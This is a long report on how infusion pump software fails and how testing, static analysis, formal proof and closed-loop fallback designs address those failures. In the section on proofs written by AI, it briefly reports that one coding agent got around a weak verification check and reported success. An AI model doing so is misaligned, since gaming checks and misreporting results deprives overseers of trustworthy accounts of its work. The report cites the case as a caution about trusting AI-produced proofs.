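There is little other evidence on linked pumps. In *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis*, Sanchez-Piedra, Heyerdahl-Viau and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to July 2024 and found only five eligible studies. All five compared hospitals before and after the introduction of linked pumps, without a control group, and the reviewers rated them all at serious risk of bias. Most of the results concerned matters such as documentation and drug-library use, not patient outcomes. Kuitunen and colleagues cite a more optimistic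 estimate, that linked pumps could have prevented 52 to 73 percent of a set of recorded errors. But the estimate is a judgment about what might have happened, and nurses may not use the link every time.

A linked pump also copies wrong orders. Lyons and colleagues found several inaccurate prescriptions that nurses had corrected before giving the drug. In another case, a doctor had deliberately ordered an antibiotic over three hours because the patient's kidneys were failing, but the nurses assumed this was a mistake and gave it over the usual three to five minutes. An automatic link would make it less likely that nurses override a correct order, but it might also make them less inclined to question a wrong one. Dose limits are therefore still useful on a linked pump, because they can catch an extreme dose whether the nurse entered it or the doctor ordered it.

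### When the limits themselves fail

Dose limits are also software, and they can fail by allowing a dose they should stop or stopping one they should allow. ICU Medical, which makes the Plum Duo and Plum Solo pumps and the LifeShield software that manages their drug libraries, recalled products for both kinds of fault in 2025 and 2026. All of these recalls were Class II.

In April 2025, ICU Medical recalled 1,701 Plum Duo pumps because one sequence of programming steps could skip the maximum-dose alert. This limit applies to drugs that nurses dose by body weight or body surface area, including many given to children and cancer patients. The company found the fault in its own testing, according to the FDA record reproduced in RecallCheck's *ICU Medical Plum Duo* (2025).

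In November it emerged that LifeShield accepted only one decimal place, instead of three, for limits on a drug's concentration, so hospitals could not always enter the limits they wanted, according to the FDA record in RegDataLab's *Z-0966-2026* (2025). The norepinephrine bag from the earlier example contains 0.016 milligrams per mL. If a hospital sets its limits in those units, the nearest values it can enter are 0.0 and 0.1. With a maximum of 0.1, the software would accept a bag six times too strong.

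A second LifeShield fault made wrong limits harder to find. When a hospital changes its library, a pharmacist reviews the changes before they go to the pumps. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall LifeShield Infusion Safety Software Suite* (2025), the summary of changes stopped working properly for some hospitals that had moved their libraries to a new version of LifeShield. Pharmacists instead had to use the version history or separate reports, or check each change individually. The fault affected only seven customers, but a single wrong limit in a library can reach every pump in a hospital.

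The December 2025 recall concerned limits that sometimes blocked a line flush nurses needed to run. Nurses often give an antibiotic as a "piggyback", a second infusion that joins the main line partway down. Afterwards the pump can flush the line with fluid from the main bag, so that the patient gets the antibiotic left in the tubing. According to the FDA record in RegDataLab's *Z-1119-2026* (2026), the pump sometimes reported a hard-limit violation and blocked the nurse from programming the flush. If the shared tubing holds 10 mL and the antibiotic came in a 100 mL bag, a tenth of the dose stays in the line until the main infusion pushes it through.

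A nurse notices a blocked flush at once, but when an alert fails to appear, the dose looks safe. In April 2026 ICU Medical warned that its pumps could start a bolus outside the soft limits without a warning. According to Health Canada's *Plum Solo and Plum Duo Precision IV Pumps*, this happened when the hospital had set both a maximum dose for the infusion and soft limits for the bolus. Hard limits still worked. The soft-limit icon was also missing from the confirmation screen, though it appeared on the delivery screen once the bolus was running.

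The recall covered 13,613 Plum Solo pumps. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Plum Solo Precision IV Pump* (2026) attributes the fault to a change in the software's design. Until an update was ready, nurses were to look for a soft-limit icon next to the bolus dose while programming, and to review the entry if it appeared. Hospitals could test for such faults by programming a few excessive doses on a pump with no patient attached whenever they install new software or a new library. The test takes minutes, but it has to include boluses and combinations of limits, because an ordinary infusion would not have revealed this fault.

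## What can testing, code analysis and proof find before release?

A manufacturer can test a pump far more thoroughly than a hospital can, but a test reveals a fault only if it includes the inputs that trigger it. Three other methods are more systematic. Static analysis examines the code without running it. Model checking examines every state that a simplified model of the software can reach. In theorem proving, a computer checks a mathematical proof that the software, or a model of it, always obeys a stated rule. Static analysis and theorem proving have exposed real faults in commercial devices. There is little evidence that any of these methods prevents injuries.

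### Why testing misses rare key sequences

*Formal Verification of Medical Device User Interfaces Using PVS* (Masci, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) describes the keypad of a real but unnamed infusion pump. The keypad has ten digit keys, a decimal point and a "clear" key, and is simple enough that its possibilities can be counted by hand. The pump accepts numbers up to 1,200 and does not allow decimals in numbers of 100 or more. If someone types 100.1, the pump ignores the decimal point and registers 1001, much as the Baxter Colleague did with 100.5.

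Twelve keys allow 12⁵ = 248,832 sequences of five presses. Of these, 201 produce the tenfold error under the published rules, so a tester pressing keys at random would trigger it about once every 1,200 sequences. A tester who chose sensible values, such as 5, 12.5 and 125, might never trigger it.

A machine could try every sequence of five presses, but there are almost 62 billion sequences of ten, which would take nearly two years at a thousand a second. Faults can also depend on timing or repetition. One Ivenix fault appeared after an alarm had been silenced 70 times, so a tester who stopped at 20 would have missed it. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Safety Research at FDA* acknowledges that nobody can test a system comprehensively unless it is very simple. Realistic tests also need a finished prototype, which is usually ready only late in development, when changes are expensive.

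But most of those key sequences lead to the same few results. Typing 5 has the same effect as typing 1, "clear" and 5. The keypad's next response depends only on the number displayed, whether it has a decimal point, how many digits follow it, and whether the pump is showing an error. That gives 4,382 possible states.

| State of the keypad | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Whole number from 0 to 1,200, no decimal point | 1,201 |
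| Whole number from 0 to 99, followed by a point | 100 |
| One decimal place, up to 99.9 | 1,000 |
| Two decimal places, up to 9.99 | 1,000 |
| Error message, with the last valid number in memory | 1,081 |

Model checking can try all 12 keys in every state, which takes 52,584 steps. A computer can finish them in under a second, and the result holds for sequences of key presses of any length.

Each added field multiplies the number of possible states. A pump with three number fields like this one, for rate, volume and time, would have about 84 billion combinations. To keep the number manageable, engineers leave details out of the model, and they may leave out the one that causes the fault.

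### Searching the code for errors

A pump's software divides by the drug's concentration to calculate the flow rate. If a rare path through the program reaches that division before anyone has entered a concentration, the program may divide by zero and crash. A test exposes this only if it follows the same path. A static-analysis tool traces paths through the code using symbols in place of numbers, and warns that the concentration could be zero.

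These tools also check for buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than it has reserved space for. If the software reserves room for eight characters and stores a ten-character message, the last two characters overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which might be the infusion rate.

The FDA turned to static analysis partly because it had trouble investigating devices that had already failed. Raoul Jetley of the FDA and Paul Anderson of GrammaTech, which sells the CodeSonar tool, explain the problem in an article excerpted in GrammaTech's *FDA's Use of CodeSonar Detailed in Embedded Systems Design*. Device software reacts to events, so a failure may depend on their exact order and be hard to reproduce. Investigators also had to read unfamiliar code by hand.

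*Static Analysis Helps FDA Investigate Infusion Pump Defects* (Anderson, Medical Design Briefs, 2011) gives the most detailed results. FDA investigators ran CodeSonar, a static analysis tool, on the 200,000 lines of code in a widely used device that had failed in the field. The article identifies the device as an infusion pump only in its title. The manufacturer already knew of 118 bugs from complaints. The tool found 82 of them, or about 70 percent, and another 45 that nobody had reported.

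This is good evidence that static analysis finds bugs that ordinary testing has missed. It is weaker evidence about safety, because Anderson doesn't say how many of the 45 could have affected a patient, and he has an interest in selling the tool. Mobility Engineering's *Static Analysis* reports an FDA case study in which static analysis of one device took 210 person-hours and found more than 100 defects. If this was the same investigation, each defect took less than two hours of work to find, which costs little compared with a recall.

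The tools also give false warnings because, according to Medical Device Network, they work without specialist knowledge about the code. For example, a tool might warn about dividing by zero even though the hospital's drug library never contains a concentration of zero. Too many false warnings could make programmers careless about real ones, just as false alarms make nurses careless about real alarms.

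Pump software can exceed 170,000 lines, far too many for people to check every path, but a stricter kind of static analysis can rule out some errors altogether. *A Formal Methods-based verification approach to medical device software analysis* (Jones, Jetley and Abraham, 2010) describes abstract interpretation, which calculates the full range of values that each variable could take. If the code rejects any concentration below 0.001, that range excludes zero, and the tool can prove that dividing by the concentration never causes a divide-by-zero error. Tools that only look for suspicious patterns cannot prove this. The proof covers a defined list of run-time errors.

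In 2010 the FDA offered to analyze manufacturers' pump code before reviewing new or modified devices. Such an analysis would probably not have flagged the 100.1 fault. The program ignores the decimal point because someone wrote it that way, and it does so without crashing or corrupting memory. To find this kind of fault, engineers first have to state what the pump should do.

### The Generic Infusion Pump project

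The FDA and the University of Pennsylvania tried to develop tests that could be run on any manufacturer's patient-controlled analgesia pump. *Formal Methods Based Development of a PCA Infusion Pump Reference Model* (Arney, Jetley and colleagues, 2007) describes their plan, which was to list the hazards, turn them into requirements, build a model that met the requirements, and derive the tests from that model.

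For the hazard analysis, they drew a diagram of the pump, tubing, patient and caregiver and asked what could go wrong with each part. The hazards ranged from air bubbles to pets pulling on the tubing. Misuse by pets or children got no design requirement of its own, because the pump's sensors can detect only its effects, such as a leak or a blockage. Other hazards led directly to requirements. To keep a bubble from reaching the patient, for example, the pump has to stop in time:

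stopping time < tubing volume ÷ (maximum flow rate × (1 + error in flow rate))

A pump that can run at 1,000 mL/h with an error of up to 10 percent has about 6.5 seconds to stop if the tubing holds 2 mL. To prevent overdoses, the pump may give a bolus only if the total stays within the maximum dose and enough time has passed since the previous bolus.

The model consisted of several state machines, which are diagrams of the conditions a system can be in and the events that move it from one condition to another. Arney and colleagues used a model checker named UPPAAL to look for deadlocks, in which the model gets stuck. They also describe checks for states with no way forward and for states that allow two conflicting moves. Such checks could expose a freeze like the one that occurred in the Ivenix pump after "0010", but only if the model included the number-entry screen.

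They then wrote safety properties in English and in logic. In English, one property requires the occlusion alarm to sound and the pump to stop when the pressure beyond the pump is too high. The printed formula requires only the alarm, so a pump that sounded the alarm and kept pushing would satisfy it. The omission may be in the paper and not in the model, but a model checker cannot detect such an omission because it checks only the formula.

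### From a proved model to a working pump

In *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software*, Kim, Ayoub and colleagues (2011) turned a later FDA model of the same kind of pump into working software. The part of the model they used had more than 50 states and 100 transitions between them. They translated it by hand into timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, so that UPPAAL could check requirements about the timing of events as well as their order.

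One requirement concerns the self-test that a pump runs when someone switches it on. In words, no bolus dose shall be possible during the self-test. In logic, with the variable names simplified, it is:

A[] not (self-test in progress and bolus requested)

"A[]" means "in every state the model can reach". UPPAAL searches those states for one in which both conditions hold. If it finds one, it can produce the sequence of events that leads there. If it finishes the search without finding one, the model satisfies the requirement. Kim and colleagues let the simulated user press any button at any moment, so the result does not depend on nurses and patients behaving sensibly.

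Other requirements state that one condition must lead to another. If someone pauses the infusion for longer than the limit, an alarm must follow:

(infusion paused and time paused > limit) → pause alarm

The FDA's list had 97 requirements, and Kim and colleagues could prove only 20 of them.

| What they could do with the requirement | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prove it on the model | 20 | No bolus during the self-test |
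| Write it in logic, but not prove it because the model lacked detail | 23 | After a fault, stop without finishing the current pump stroke |
| Check it only on the finished pump | 31 | Put the date and time on each log entry |
| None of these, because it was vague or concerned the pump's surroundings | 23 | Keep interruptions "minimal" at low flow rates |

All 20 requirements held, but only after the researchers added time limits and other details missing from the FDA's model. Some of the formulas were also narrower than the original requirements. For example, the FDA wanted no normal boluses while the pump is alarming. The formula Kim and colleagues print rules out a bolus only during the alarm for an unknown drug. They may have checked other alarms separately, but a reader who saw only that the requirement passed could easily assume it covered them all.

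A software tool generated C code from the checked model. The researchers had to write code by hand to supply the clock, receive button presses and control the hardware. They thought the most error-prone part of this kind of development was separating the generated code from its simulated surroundings. Because the UPPAAL proofs did not cover the handwritten code, the researchers installed all the code on hardware from a used pump and tested it. In one test, they paused the infusion for longer than the limit and confirmed that the alarm went off.

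The proof did not cover the sensors either. Kim and colleagues did not model the component that calculates how much drug is left. They proved that the pump raises an alarm when it receives an "empty reservoir" signal, but not that the signal arrives when the reservoir is nearly empty.

Timing can also differ between the model and the hardware. Suppose an alarm must be raised within two seconds of a fault, and the model raises it at exactly two seconds. If the real sensor and processor add 0.3 seconds, the pump's alarm is late even though the model met the limit. A later thesis, *Safety-Assured Model-Based Development of Real-Time Embedded Software for the Gpca Infusion Pump*, proposes measuring such delays and adjusting the software's time limits to compensate, and demonstrates this on several pumps.

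None of this work determines whether a pump should stop or continue after a fault. In Arney and colleagues' model, every alarm stops the pump. Stopping is usually right for an opioid, but it can be dangerous for norepinephrine. Proving that a norepinephrine pump follows the same rule would guarantee that every alarm, including a false one, interrupts the drug.

### Proving properties of a number keypad

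Masci and colleagues, who included FDA researchers, worked in the opposite direction, starting from the code of an existing pump. They translated about 2,000 lines of C++ by hand into the language of PVS, a theorem prover. They then stated rules based on principles of good interface design, such as giving users feedback on what they have done. One rule was that after someone presses the decimal point, the pump must either have registered a point or show an error:

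for every state *s*: point registered(*s′*) or error(*s′*)

Here *s′* is the state after the key press. In the pump's code, pressing the decimal point has an effect only if the displayed number is below 100. At 100, the pump neither registers the point nor shows an error, so the rule fails. The researchers traced the failure to the key sequence 1 0 0 . 1 and confirmed the fault on the real pump.

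The analysis revealed three other faults. The pump rejected 200.1 with the message "HIGH", although it accepted whole numbers up to 1,200. It turned 9.9.1 into 9.91 and 10.09 into 10 without a warning. The researchers found similar faults when they tried the same kinds of input on another manufacturer's pump.

Engineers can use a theorem prover to reason about all numbers below 100 at once instead of listing them. This avoids the explosion in the number of states but takes more expertise. Masci and colleagues had to guide PVS through twenty theorems to find the decimal point fault, and completed only part of the analysis. They also lacked the pump's design documents and some of the code it relied on, so they needed to try the key sequences on the pump to confirm that the faults were real.

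The decimal point rule would not have caught every fault involving that key. When someone types 9.9.1, the pump ignores the second point, but the rule still holds because the pump has already registered the first. A manufacturer could prove that its pump follows this rule and still sell a pump that accepts malformed numbers.

Such rules are easier to apply before the code exists. In *Model-Based Development of the Generic PCA Infusion Pump User Interface Prototype* (2013), researchers specified a pump's interface in PVS, checked it against FDA safety requirements, and generated the prototype's code from the same specification. This avoids translating C++ by hand, which could introduce new errors or leave out errors that were in the original code.

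### Do these methods prevent injuries?

None of these pump studies compared injuries, deaths or recalls with and without the methods. The FDA says model-based design produces software that is "far more robust", but its research page gives no figures for this. In 2007, Arney and colleagues wrote that they still had to show manufacturers that the approach was faster, better and cheaper, and that they had yet to compare their model with real pumps.

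The evidence that these methods prevent injuries is therefore indirect. Static analysis found 45 unreported bugs in one device, and Masci and colleagues found dangerous data-entry faults in pumps from two manufacturers. CHI-MED's *Infusion pumps*, a page from a research project on medical devices, reports that regulators and hospitals use the project's results to raise awareness of such problems. Fixing these faults would probably prevent some injuries, but these studies don't show how many.

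A proof about software also cannot rule out many dangerous pump faults. Even if the code is proven to handle each key press correctly, a keypad whose contacts bounce can send two signals for one press. In the Edmonton chemotherapy overdose, the pump ran as the nurse had programmed it. A chapter published by the National Academies attributes most problems with medical device software to a failure to apply known engineering techniques, especially in specifying requirements and analyzing how people use the device. A proof can show only that a design meets its written requirements, so it is most useful after the requirements and use analysis are done.

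### Proofs written by AI

Industry has rarely used proof, mainly because it takes so much work. According to Arney and colleagues, most device manufacturers avoided formal methods as too complex and time-consuming. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) shows that even a simple function that calculates a quadratic can need more lines of formal annotation than of code. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software to the effort of writing proofs by hand. In its approach, an ordinary coding agent receives a whole statement and decides how to prove it.

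AI has now greatly reduced the effort that proofs require. In October 2026, AI agents guided by one researcher began proving the safety of a program that translates code into machine instructions as it runs, and they had the first complete safety theorem two weeks later (*SafeJIT*, 2026). Agents also wrote the program and made 1,395 of the project's 1,411 recorded changes. Another team used many agents in parallel to verify xv6, a small operating system, and produced 1.6 million lines in the proof language Rocq (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026). People don't have to read most of those lines, because Rocq checks every proof.

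The security programs in *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) are closer to pump software because they run directly on a processor without an operating system, as the software in many small devices does. Agents wrote and proved the programs, and the cost of this level of assurance fell roughly 20- to 40-fold. Some defects survived the proofs. One encoder was correct for only one of its settings, and a function that derived encryption keys mixed up their order but still passed every check. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

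These failures support the argument in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) that AI has made candidate proofs easier to produce but not, by itself, easier to trust. The proof checker can confirm each step, but people still have to decide whether the theorem is the right one to prove. *Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements* (2025) describes turning plain-language requirements into formal ones as a central challenge.

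In *Formally Verified Code Synthesis for Structured Data Translation*, Samplawski and Cobb (2026) had language models write programs that convert readings from a pulse oximeter, a finger clip that measures pulse and blood oxygen, into a standard medical format. The theorem prover PVS checked each program. On average, 37 percent of the programs passed, and the first passing program in each run cost 18 cents and took about ten minutes.

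The theorem guarantees that any valid input produces output in the right format, but not that the output is correct. A program that reported an oxygen level of 98 percent for every patient would satisfy it, because the format requires only a number. The definition of valid input is also narrow, allowing only a pulse from 59 to 82 and an oxygen level from 88 to 100 percent, plus one special code for each. The theorem does not cover a patient with a pulse of 120 or an oxygen level of 80 percent, though the program might still handle the reading correctly. Samplawski and Cobb report that all ten runs arrived at essentially the same translation, which is reassuring about the programs but does not make the theorem guarantee anything more.

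For infusion pumps, making proofs easier to produce would help most with the 23 requirements that Kim and colleagues could write in logic but not prove. An agent could add the missing detail to the model and attempt the proofs, and engineers would then check that the added detail matched the real pump. Easier proofs would help less with the other 23 requirements, which were vague or concerned the pump's surroundings. For example, before an agent can prove that interruptions are "minimal" at low flow rates, someone who knows the drugs has to decide how many seconds a patient can safely go without the drug.

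## How do self-adjusting pumps hand control back to people?

A closed-loop system sets the dose from a sensor's readings, so it can fail in a way that ordinary pumps can't. If the sensor falls off, even a pump that works perfectly has no basis for setting the dose.

The device then needs a fallback mode, which the FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) defines as the mode the device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. This is often open-loop delivery, in which the pump runs at a set rate regardless of how the patient responds.

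### When an insulin pump loses its glucose sensor

Most automated insulin systems are "hybrid" closed loops, in which users still have to program a bolus for each meal, as *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* explains. The software on Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first such system on the market, changed the basal rate every five minutes based on sensor readings, according to *Current Diabetes Technology*.

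Glucose readings can stop for ordinary reasons, such as the user rolling over in bed and blocking the radio signal, or the sensor coming loose. One missing reading hardly matters, because glucose seldom changes much in five minutes and the insulin already under the skin keeps working for hours. As the gap grows, the last reading becomes a worse guide, so a cautious design responds in stages. The times in this table are invented for illustration, and real systems differ.

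| Time without a reading | Insulin delivery | Message to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 minutes | Automatic, using the last readings | None |
| 15 to 60 minutes | Reduced automatic mode: a steady rate no higher than the preset one, and no correction doses | Icon on the screen |
| More than 60 minutes | Manual mode: the preset basal rate | Alarm that repeats until the user responds |

The reduced mode risks giving slightly too little insulin to avoid giving too much. This is reasonable for an hour, because severely low glucose can make someone lose consciousness, while an hour of moderately high glucose does little harm.

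The last row resembles what real systems do. *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies* reports that all existing closed-loop systems return to the user's preset basal rate in manual mode if they fail. The Omnipod 5 can also revert to manual mode when the user's glucose has been high for a set time. This makes sense because a reading that stays high despite extra insulin may mean that the sensor is wrong or that the insulin isn't reaching the body. If the sensor is wrong, further automatic increases could be dangerous.

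The weak point of this fallback is the preset rate, which someone may have entered months earlier. While the automation works, it can compensate for an outdated rate, so people have little reason to correct the setting. Suppose the preset rate is 1 unit an hour, but the software has recently averaged 0.7. If the sensor fails at bedtime and the user sleeps for eight hours, the pump delivers 2.4 units more than the software would have. For someone whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit, the extra insulin would lower it by 120 mg/dL, enough to turn a normal bedtime reading of 150 into a life-threatening low. A pump could avoid this by falling back to the preset rate or the recent automatic average, whichever is lower.

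The 670G kept one protection in manual mode, which could suspend insulin up to 30 minutes before glucose reached a preset low. This feature also needed sensor readings, so it helped only if automatic mode had ended for a reason other than missing readings.

Returning to automatic mode also has risks. If the user injects 4 units with a syringe during the outage, the pump has no record of them. If glucose is still high when the sensor comes back, the software may add a correction on top of insulin that hasn't taken effect yet. The FDA recommends that, before resuming automatic delivery, devices ask users what they gave by hand.

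### A painkiller pump that needs permission to run

With patient-controlled painkillers, a closed loop has to stop the opioid before the patient's breathing becomes dangerously weak, but it doesn't have to find the ideal dose. Pajic, Mangharam and colleagues (2012) analyzed such a system in *Model-Driven Safety Analysis of Closed-Loop Medical Systems*. A pulse oximeter sends the patient's heart rate and blood oxygen to a computer called the supervisor, which decides whether the infusion may continue. In the version that mLab's *physiological control systems* describes, the pump delivers the drug at its programmed rate unless the supervisor sends a stop signal.

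That arrangement fails badly if the connection breaks. If the patient's oxygen then falls, the supervisor's signal never reaches the pump, which keeps delivering the drug. *A Safety Argument Strategy for PCA Closed-Loop Systems* gives network failure as an example of the new hazards of connecting medical devices. A nurse who trusts the interlock might also check the patient less often, in which case a broken interlock could be worse than none.

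Pajic and colleagues also describe a design that remains safe in open loop when the network fails. One way to do this is to let the pump run only while it has a permission that expires. For example, the supervisor could send a 60-second permission every 10 seconds as long as the oxygen readings are acceptable, and each new permission would restart a countdown inside the pump. If oxygen falls, the supervisor stops sending permissions and can also order an immediate stop. If someone unplugs the network cable, the supervisor crashes, or the oximeter slips off the patient's finger, the permissions also stop, and the pump halts within a minute without needing to identify the fault.

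Several details determine whether this works:

- The countdown has to start from the time of the oxygen reading, not from the time the message arrives. Otherwise a message that spent two minutes stuck in the network would allow another minute of opioid on the strength of an old reading.
- Boluses need a stricter rule than the background flow. At 1 mg of morphine an hour, the pump delivers less than 0.02 mg in the last 60 seconds, but a patient who presses the button in that time might get a whole milligram. The pump could refuse a bolus unless its latest permission is only a few seconds old.
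- A very short permission causes needless stops. If the network loses 5 percent of messages at random, a 20-second permission will run out by chance about twenty times a day, and a 60-second one about once in twenty years. Real losses come in clusters, for instance when a porter wheels the patient out of wireless range, so stops would be more common than this.

To check the safety of the closed loop, Pajic and colleagues combined a detailed simulation of how the drug affects the patient over time with a simpler model made of timed automata, like those Kim and colleagues checked. The simpler model can miss a danger if its timing is too optimistic. If a patient could go from the alarm threshold to serious harm in three minutes, for example, the delays in the oximeter, network and pump have to add up to less than that, with time left for the opioid already in the blood to act. They showed that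 the simpler model preserved the crucial timing, so that its errors would be on the safe side.

The result still depends on how well the simulated patient resembles real ones and on blood oxygen being a good warning sign. It often isn't for patients receiving extra oxygen, who can keep a normal reading for some time while breathing far too little. This is one reason to prefer a monitor of exhaled carbon dioxide, the safeguard investigators at the Veterans Health Administration favored.

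Stopping the pump when the network fails is safe here only because the drug is an opioid. With norepinephrine, the same design would dangerously interrupt treatment every time the network failed. Designers could keep the expiring permission but require it only for changing the rate, so that the pump holds a steady rate when the permission expires.

### Holding the rate for blood-pressure drugs

Sriram, Abar and colleagues (2026) propose much the same fallback in *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*. If something goes wrong, their system could switch to a fixed infusion rate within set limits and sound "strident alarms". They suggest this for future work and did not test it. They tested the controller itself in computer simulations, on a bag of saline and in two anesthetized pigs.

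Their controller calculates its output from the error *e*, the gap between the target pressure and the measured one:

output = *K*p × *e* + *K*i × (sum of *e* over time) + *K*d × (rate of change of *e*)

The first term responds to the present gap, the second grows if the gap persists, and the third slows the correction if pressure is already changing fast. The three constants set the weight of each term.

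The second term complicates the choice of fixed rate. Suppose the target is 65 mmHg and the reading freezes at 50, so that *e* stays at 15. With the constants from the simulations, 0.3 for *K*p and 0.014 for *K*i, the first term is 4.5 and the second grows by 0.21 every second. After one minute the output has risen from 4.5 to 17.1, almost a fourfold increase, while the patient's true pressure may be climbing steeply. If the software then detects the frozen reading and holds the last rate, the overdose continues. A rate from several minutes before the fault would be safer, and so would an upper limit close to what the patient has recently needed.

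Some errors would never trigger the fallback. The pressure sensor has to be level with the patient's heart. If someone lowers the bed by 20 cm and leaves the sensor on its pole, the reading is about 15 mmHg too low, and the controller will hold the patient's pressure at 80 mmHg instead of 65. Sriram and colleagues cite a database of 10,518 voluntary reports of problems in anesthesia, of which 27 involved this kind of pressure-monitoring equipment. In six of the 27, the sensor was at the wrong height, and one of those patients had unrecognized low blood pressure and multiple organ failure. Voluntary reports can't be used to estimate how common the mistake is. Sriram and colleagues note that the main safeguard at present is often a clinician who sees that the reading doesn't match the patient's condition.

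A pump should also hand over control when its drug can't fix the problem, as the pig experiments show. With clevidipine, a drug that lowers blood pressure, the system kept pressure within 5 mmHg of the target for 94 percent of the time after first reaching it. With norepinephrine the figure was 57 percent, and the pressure never settled. The second pig was undergoing major surgery and had probably lost a lot of blood, which calls for a transfusion. The pump was not at fault, but no dose of norepinephrine would have been enough. The controller should alert staff when the dose has been at its maximum for some time and pressure still hasn't reached the target. The FDA recommends warnings of this kind.

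### How much the MiniMed 670G asked of its users

Handovers are more common, and more annoying, when the automation depends on regular chores. To use the automatic mode on the 670G, people had to prick a finger and calibrate the sensor every 12 hours, and again whenever the pump prompted them. If a prompt came in the middle of the night, they had to wake up or risk losing automatic control. According to *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*, users were also supposed to confirm a sensor reading by fingerstick before choosing a dose from it. Someone who had just taken over therefore needed a blood test before acting on a reading that the software could use without one.

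The system did improve glucose control. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that in the trial that led to the system's approval, which had no control group, 94 adults raised their time in the target range from 69 to 74 percent, and 30 adolescents from 60 to 67 percent. Nobody had a severe low or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid caused by too little insulin. But the trial lasted only three months, and people in trials get more attention than most patients, so it is poor evidence of how many would tire of the system at home.

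With good preparation, people could keep using the 670G insulin pump for at least three months. In *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system*, children and adolescents learned to use it in planned steps, and none dropped out during the next three months. They may have been unusually motivated, since about a fifth of the eligible candidates declined to take part.

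The median participant in that study used the sensor 92 percent of the time, so even in this well-prepared group, the typical user went without readings for an average of about two hours a day. An earlier report found sensor use of 88.6 percent among adolescents, which leaves almost three hours a day without readings. Because the automatic mode can't work for long without readings, these figures put a rough upper limit on its use. The time outside automatic mode was probably longer than these gaps, because a missed calibration could end automation while the user was still wearing the sensor.

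Medtronic discontinued the 670G in 2021. Its immediate successor, the 770G, used the same algorithm, but the later 780G lets users adjust the glucose target and gives correction boluses automatically. In a trial in adolescents and young adults, the 780G's algorithm kept glucose in range for longer than the 670G and produced fewer alerts, with similar time spent below range.

Exits from automatic mode can become very rare. In *Impact on glucometric variables and quality of life*, 28 children and adolescents started on the 780G. Forty-eight hours after they switched to automatic mode, it was running 99.82 percent of the time, leaving less than three minutes a day outside it. The group was small and in its first days with automatic mode, when enthusiasm and support were probably at their highest. Still, the contrast with the 670G suggests that many handovers result from a system's design and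 could be avoided.

### Can people take over in time?

Fewer handovers also give users less practice. The FDA uses "skill degradation" for the loss of ability that can follow when automation consistently makes and carries out decisions. In *A qualitative study of clinician attitudes towards closed‐loop systems*, English clinicians feared that users would lose the skills for daily injections and then need them when something broke. *What Training, Support, and Resourcing Do Health Professionals Need to Support People* reports a related worry among health professionals in a trial with newly diagnosed patients. Some of these patients may never have managed their diabetes for long without automation, and those whose glucose was under control contacted the clinic less, so staff had fewer chances to teach them how to adjust basal rates and mealtime doses if the device failed.

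These are opinions from interviews, and neither study measured whether closed-loop users handle a failure worse than other people. But the concern is plausible, and a clinic could address it with little effort by asking users to spend a day in manual mode twice a year. This would also reveal an outdated basal rate while the sensor was still working.

People on insulin who notice the failure can usually test their blood, look up their settings and inject by hand before they come to much harm. A nurse taking over norepinephrine has only minutes, and finding the right dose can take much longer. Sriram and colleagues cite a study in which intensive care nurses followed detailed instructions to adjust norepinephrine every one or two minutes. The nurses took a median of 32 minutes to reach the goal, and more than 65 minutes in a quarter of cases. In a trial of blood-pressure drugs, more than two-thirds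 of hourly readings were outside the target range, even though the staff knew they were part of a study.

This is a strong argument for holding a steady rate. If the controller stopped the drug and called a nurse, most of the drug would be gone from the blood before the nurse found a suitable dose. If it holds a rate that was right ten minutes ago, the nurse starts close to a suitable dose. A takeover would probably be faster than the 32-minute figure in that case, because those nurses were trying to reach a target rather than maintain one.

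Good automation can also hide how sick a patient has become. The FDA warns that a device may keep a measurement stable by changing the treatment, so the alarm that would have alerted staff never sounds. For example, a patient's mean pressure might stay at 65 mmHg all night while the controller raises norepinephrine from 0.1 to 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute. A nurse who glances at the pressure would see nothing wrong. If the controller then failed, the nurse would take over a patient who is much sicker than at the start of the shift. A graph of the dose over the past few hours, next to the pressure, would make the change obvious.

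Sriram and colleagues expect staff to be close by, because patients who need automatic blood pressure control are critically ill. They also foresee using it in ambulances, on military transport, in Antarctica and in space, partly because skilled people are scarce there. A loud alarm is a weak fallback in such places because there may be nobody to take over. The controller would need backup sensors and a second pump to keep working through a fault on its own.

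### What the FDA and the international standard ask for

The FDA guidance is not binding, but it is specific about handovers. It recommends that manufacturers:

- make sure that a device in fallback mode doesn't get in the way of a user who is trying to take over
- take account of how long users need to react, whether they can reach the controls, and what training they have
- show in tests that users can respond to the fallback and carry out the tasks it requires
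- have the device explain why it changed mode, which mode it is in, how much drug it has given and how to fix the problem
- keep a log of mode changes and of each time a clinician intervenes.

If the instructions rely on the user to notice a danger and step in, the manufacturer should provide test results showing that this safeguard is adequate. This is a higher standard than that of many recall notices, which simply told nurses or patients to be careful. The FDA also suggests letting trainees experience automation failures during practice, so that they don't first encounter one while treating a real patient.

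The guidance allows different fallbacks for different devices, because what is safe varies with the patient and the setting. In one example, a pump whose sensor has come off alerts the user and continues to deliver the drug at a predetermined level. That suits insulin or norepinephrine but could be a poor choice for an opioid if the missing sensor is the one that would show the patient had stopped breathing.

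For details, the FDA refers manufacturers to IEC 60601-1-10, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission. The current edition, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), covers many types of closed-loop controllers, including neural networks, and warns that classical ways of validating software may not be enough for them. According to the consultancy Johner Institute's *closed loop systems*, the standard requires alarms on devices that need a fallback, limits on output where necessary, records of how the system behaved, and an analysis of the disturbances that could upset the controller. The FDA gives no specific recommendations on controllers that use machine learning and asks manufacturers to discuss their plans with it.

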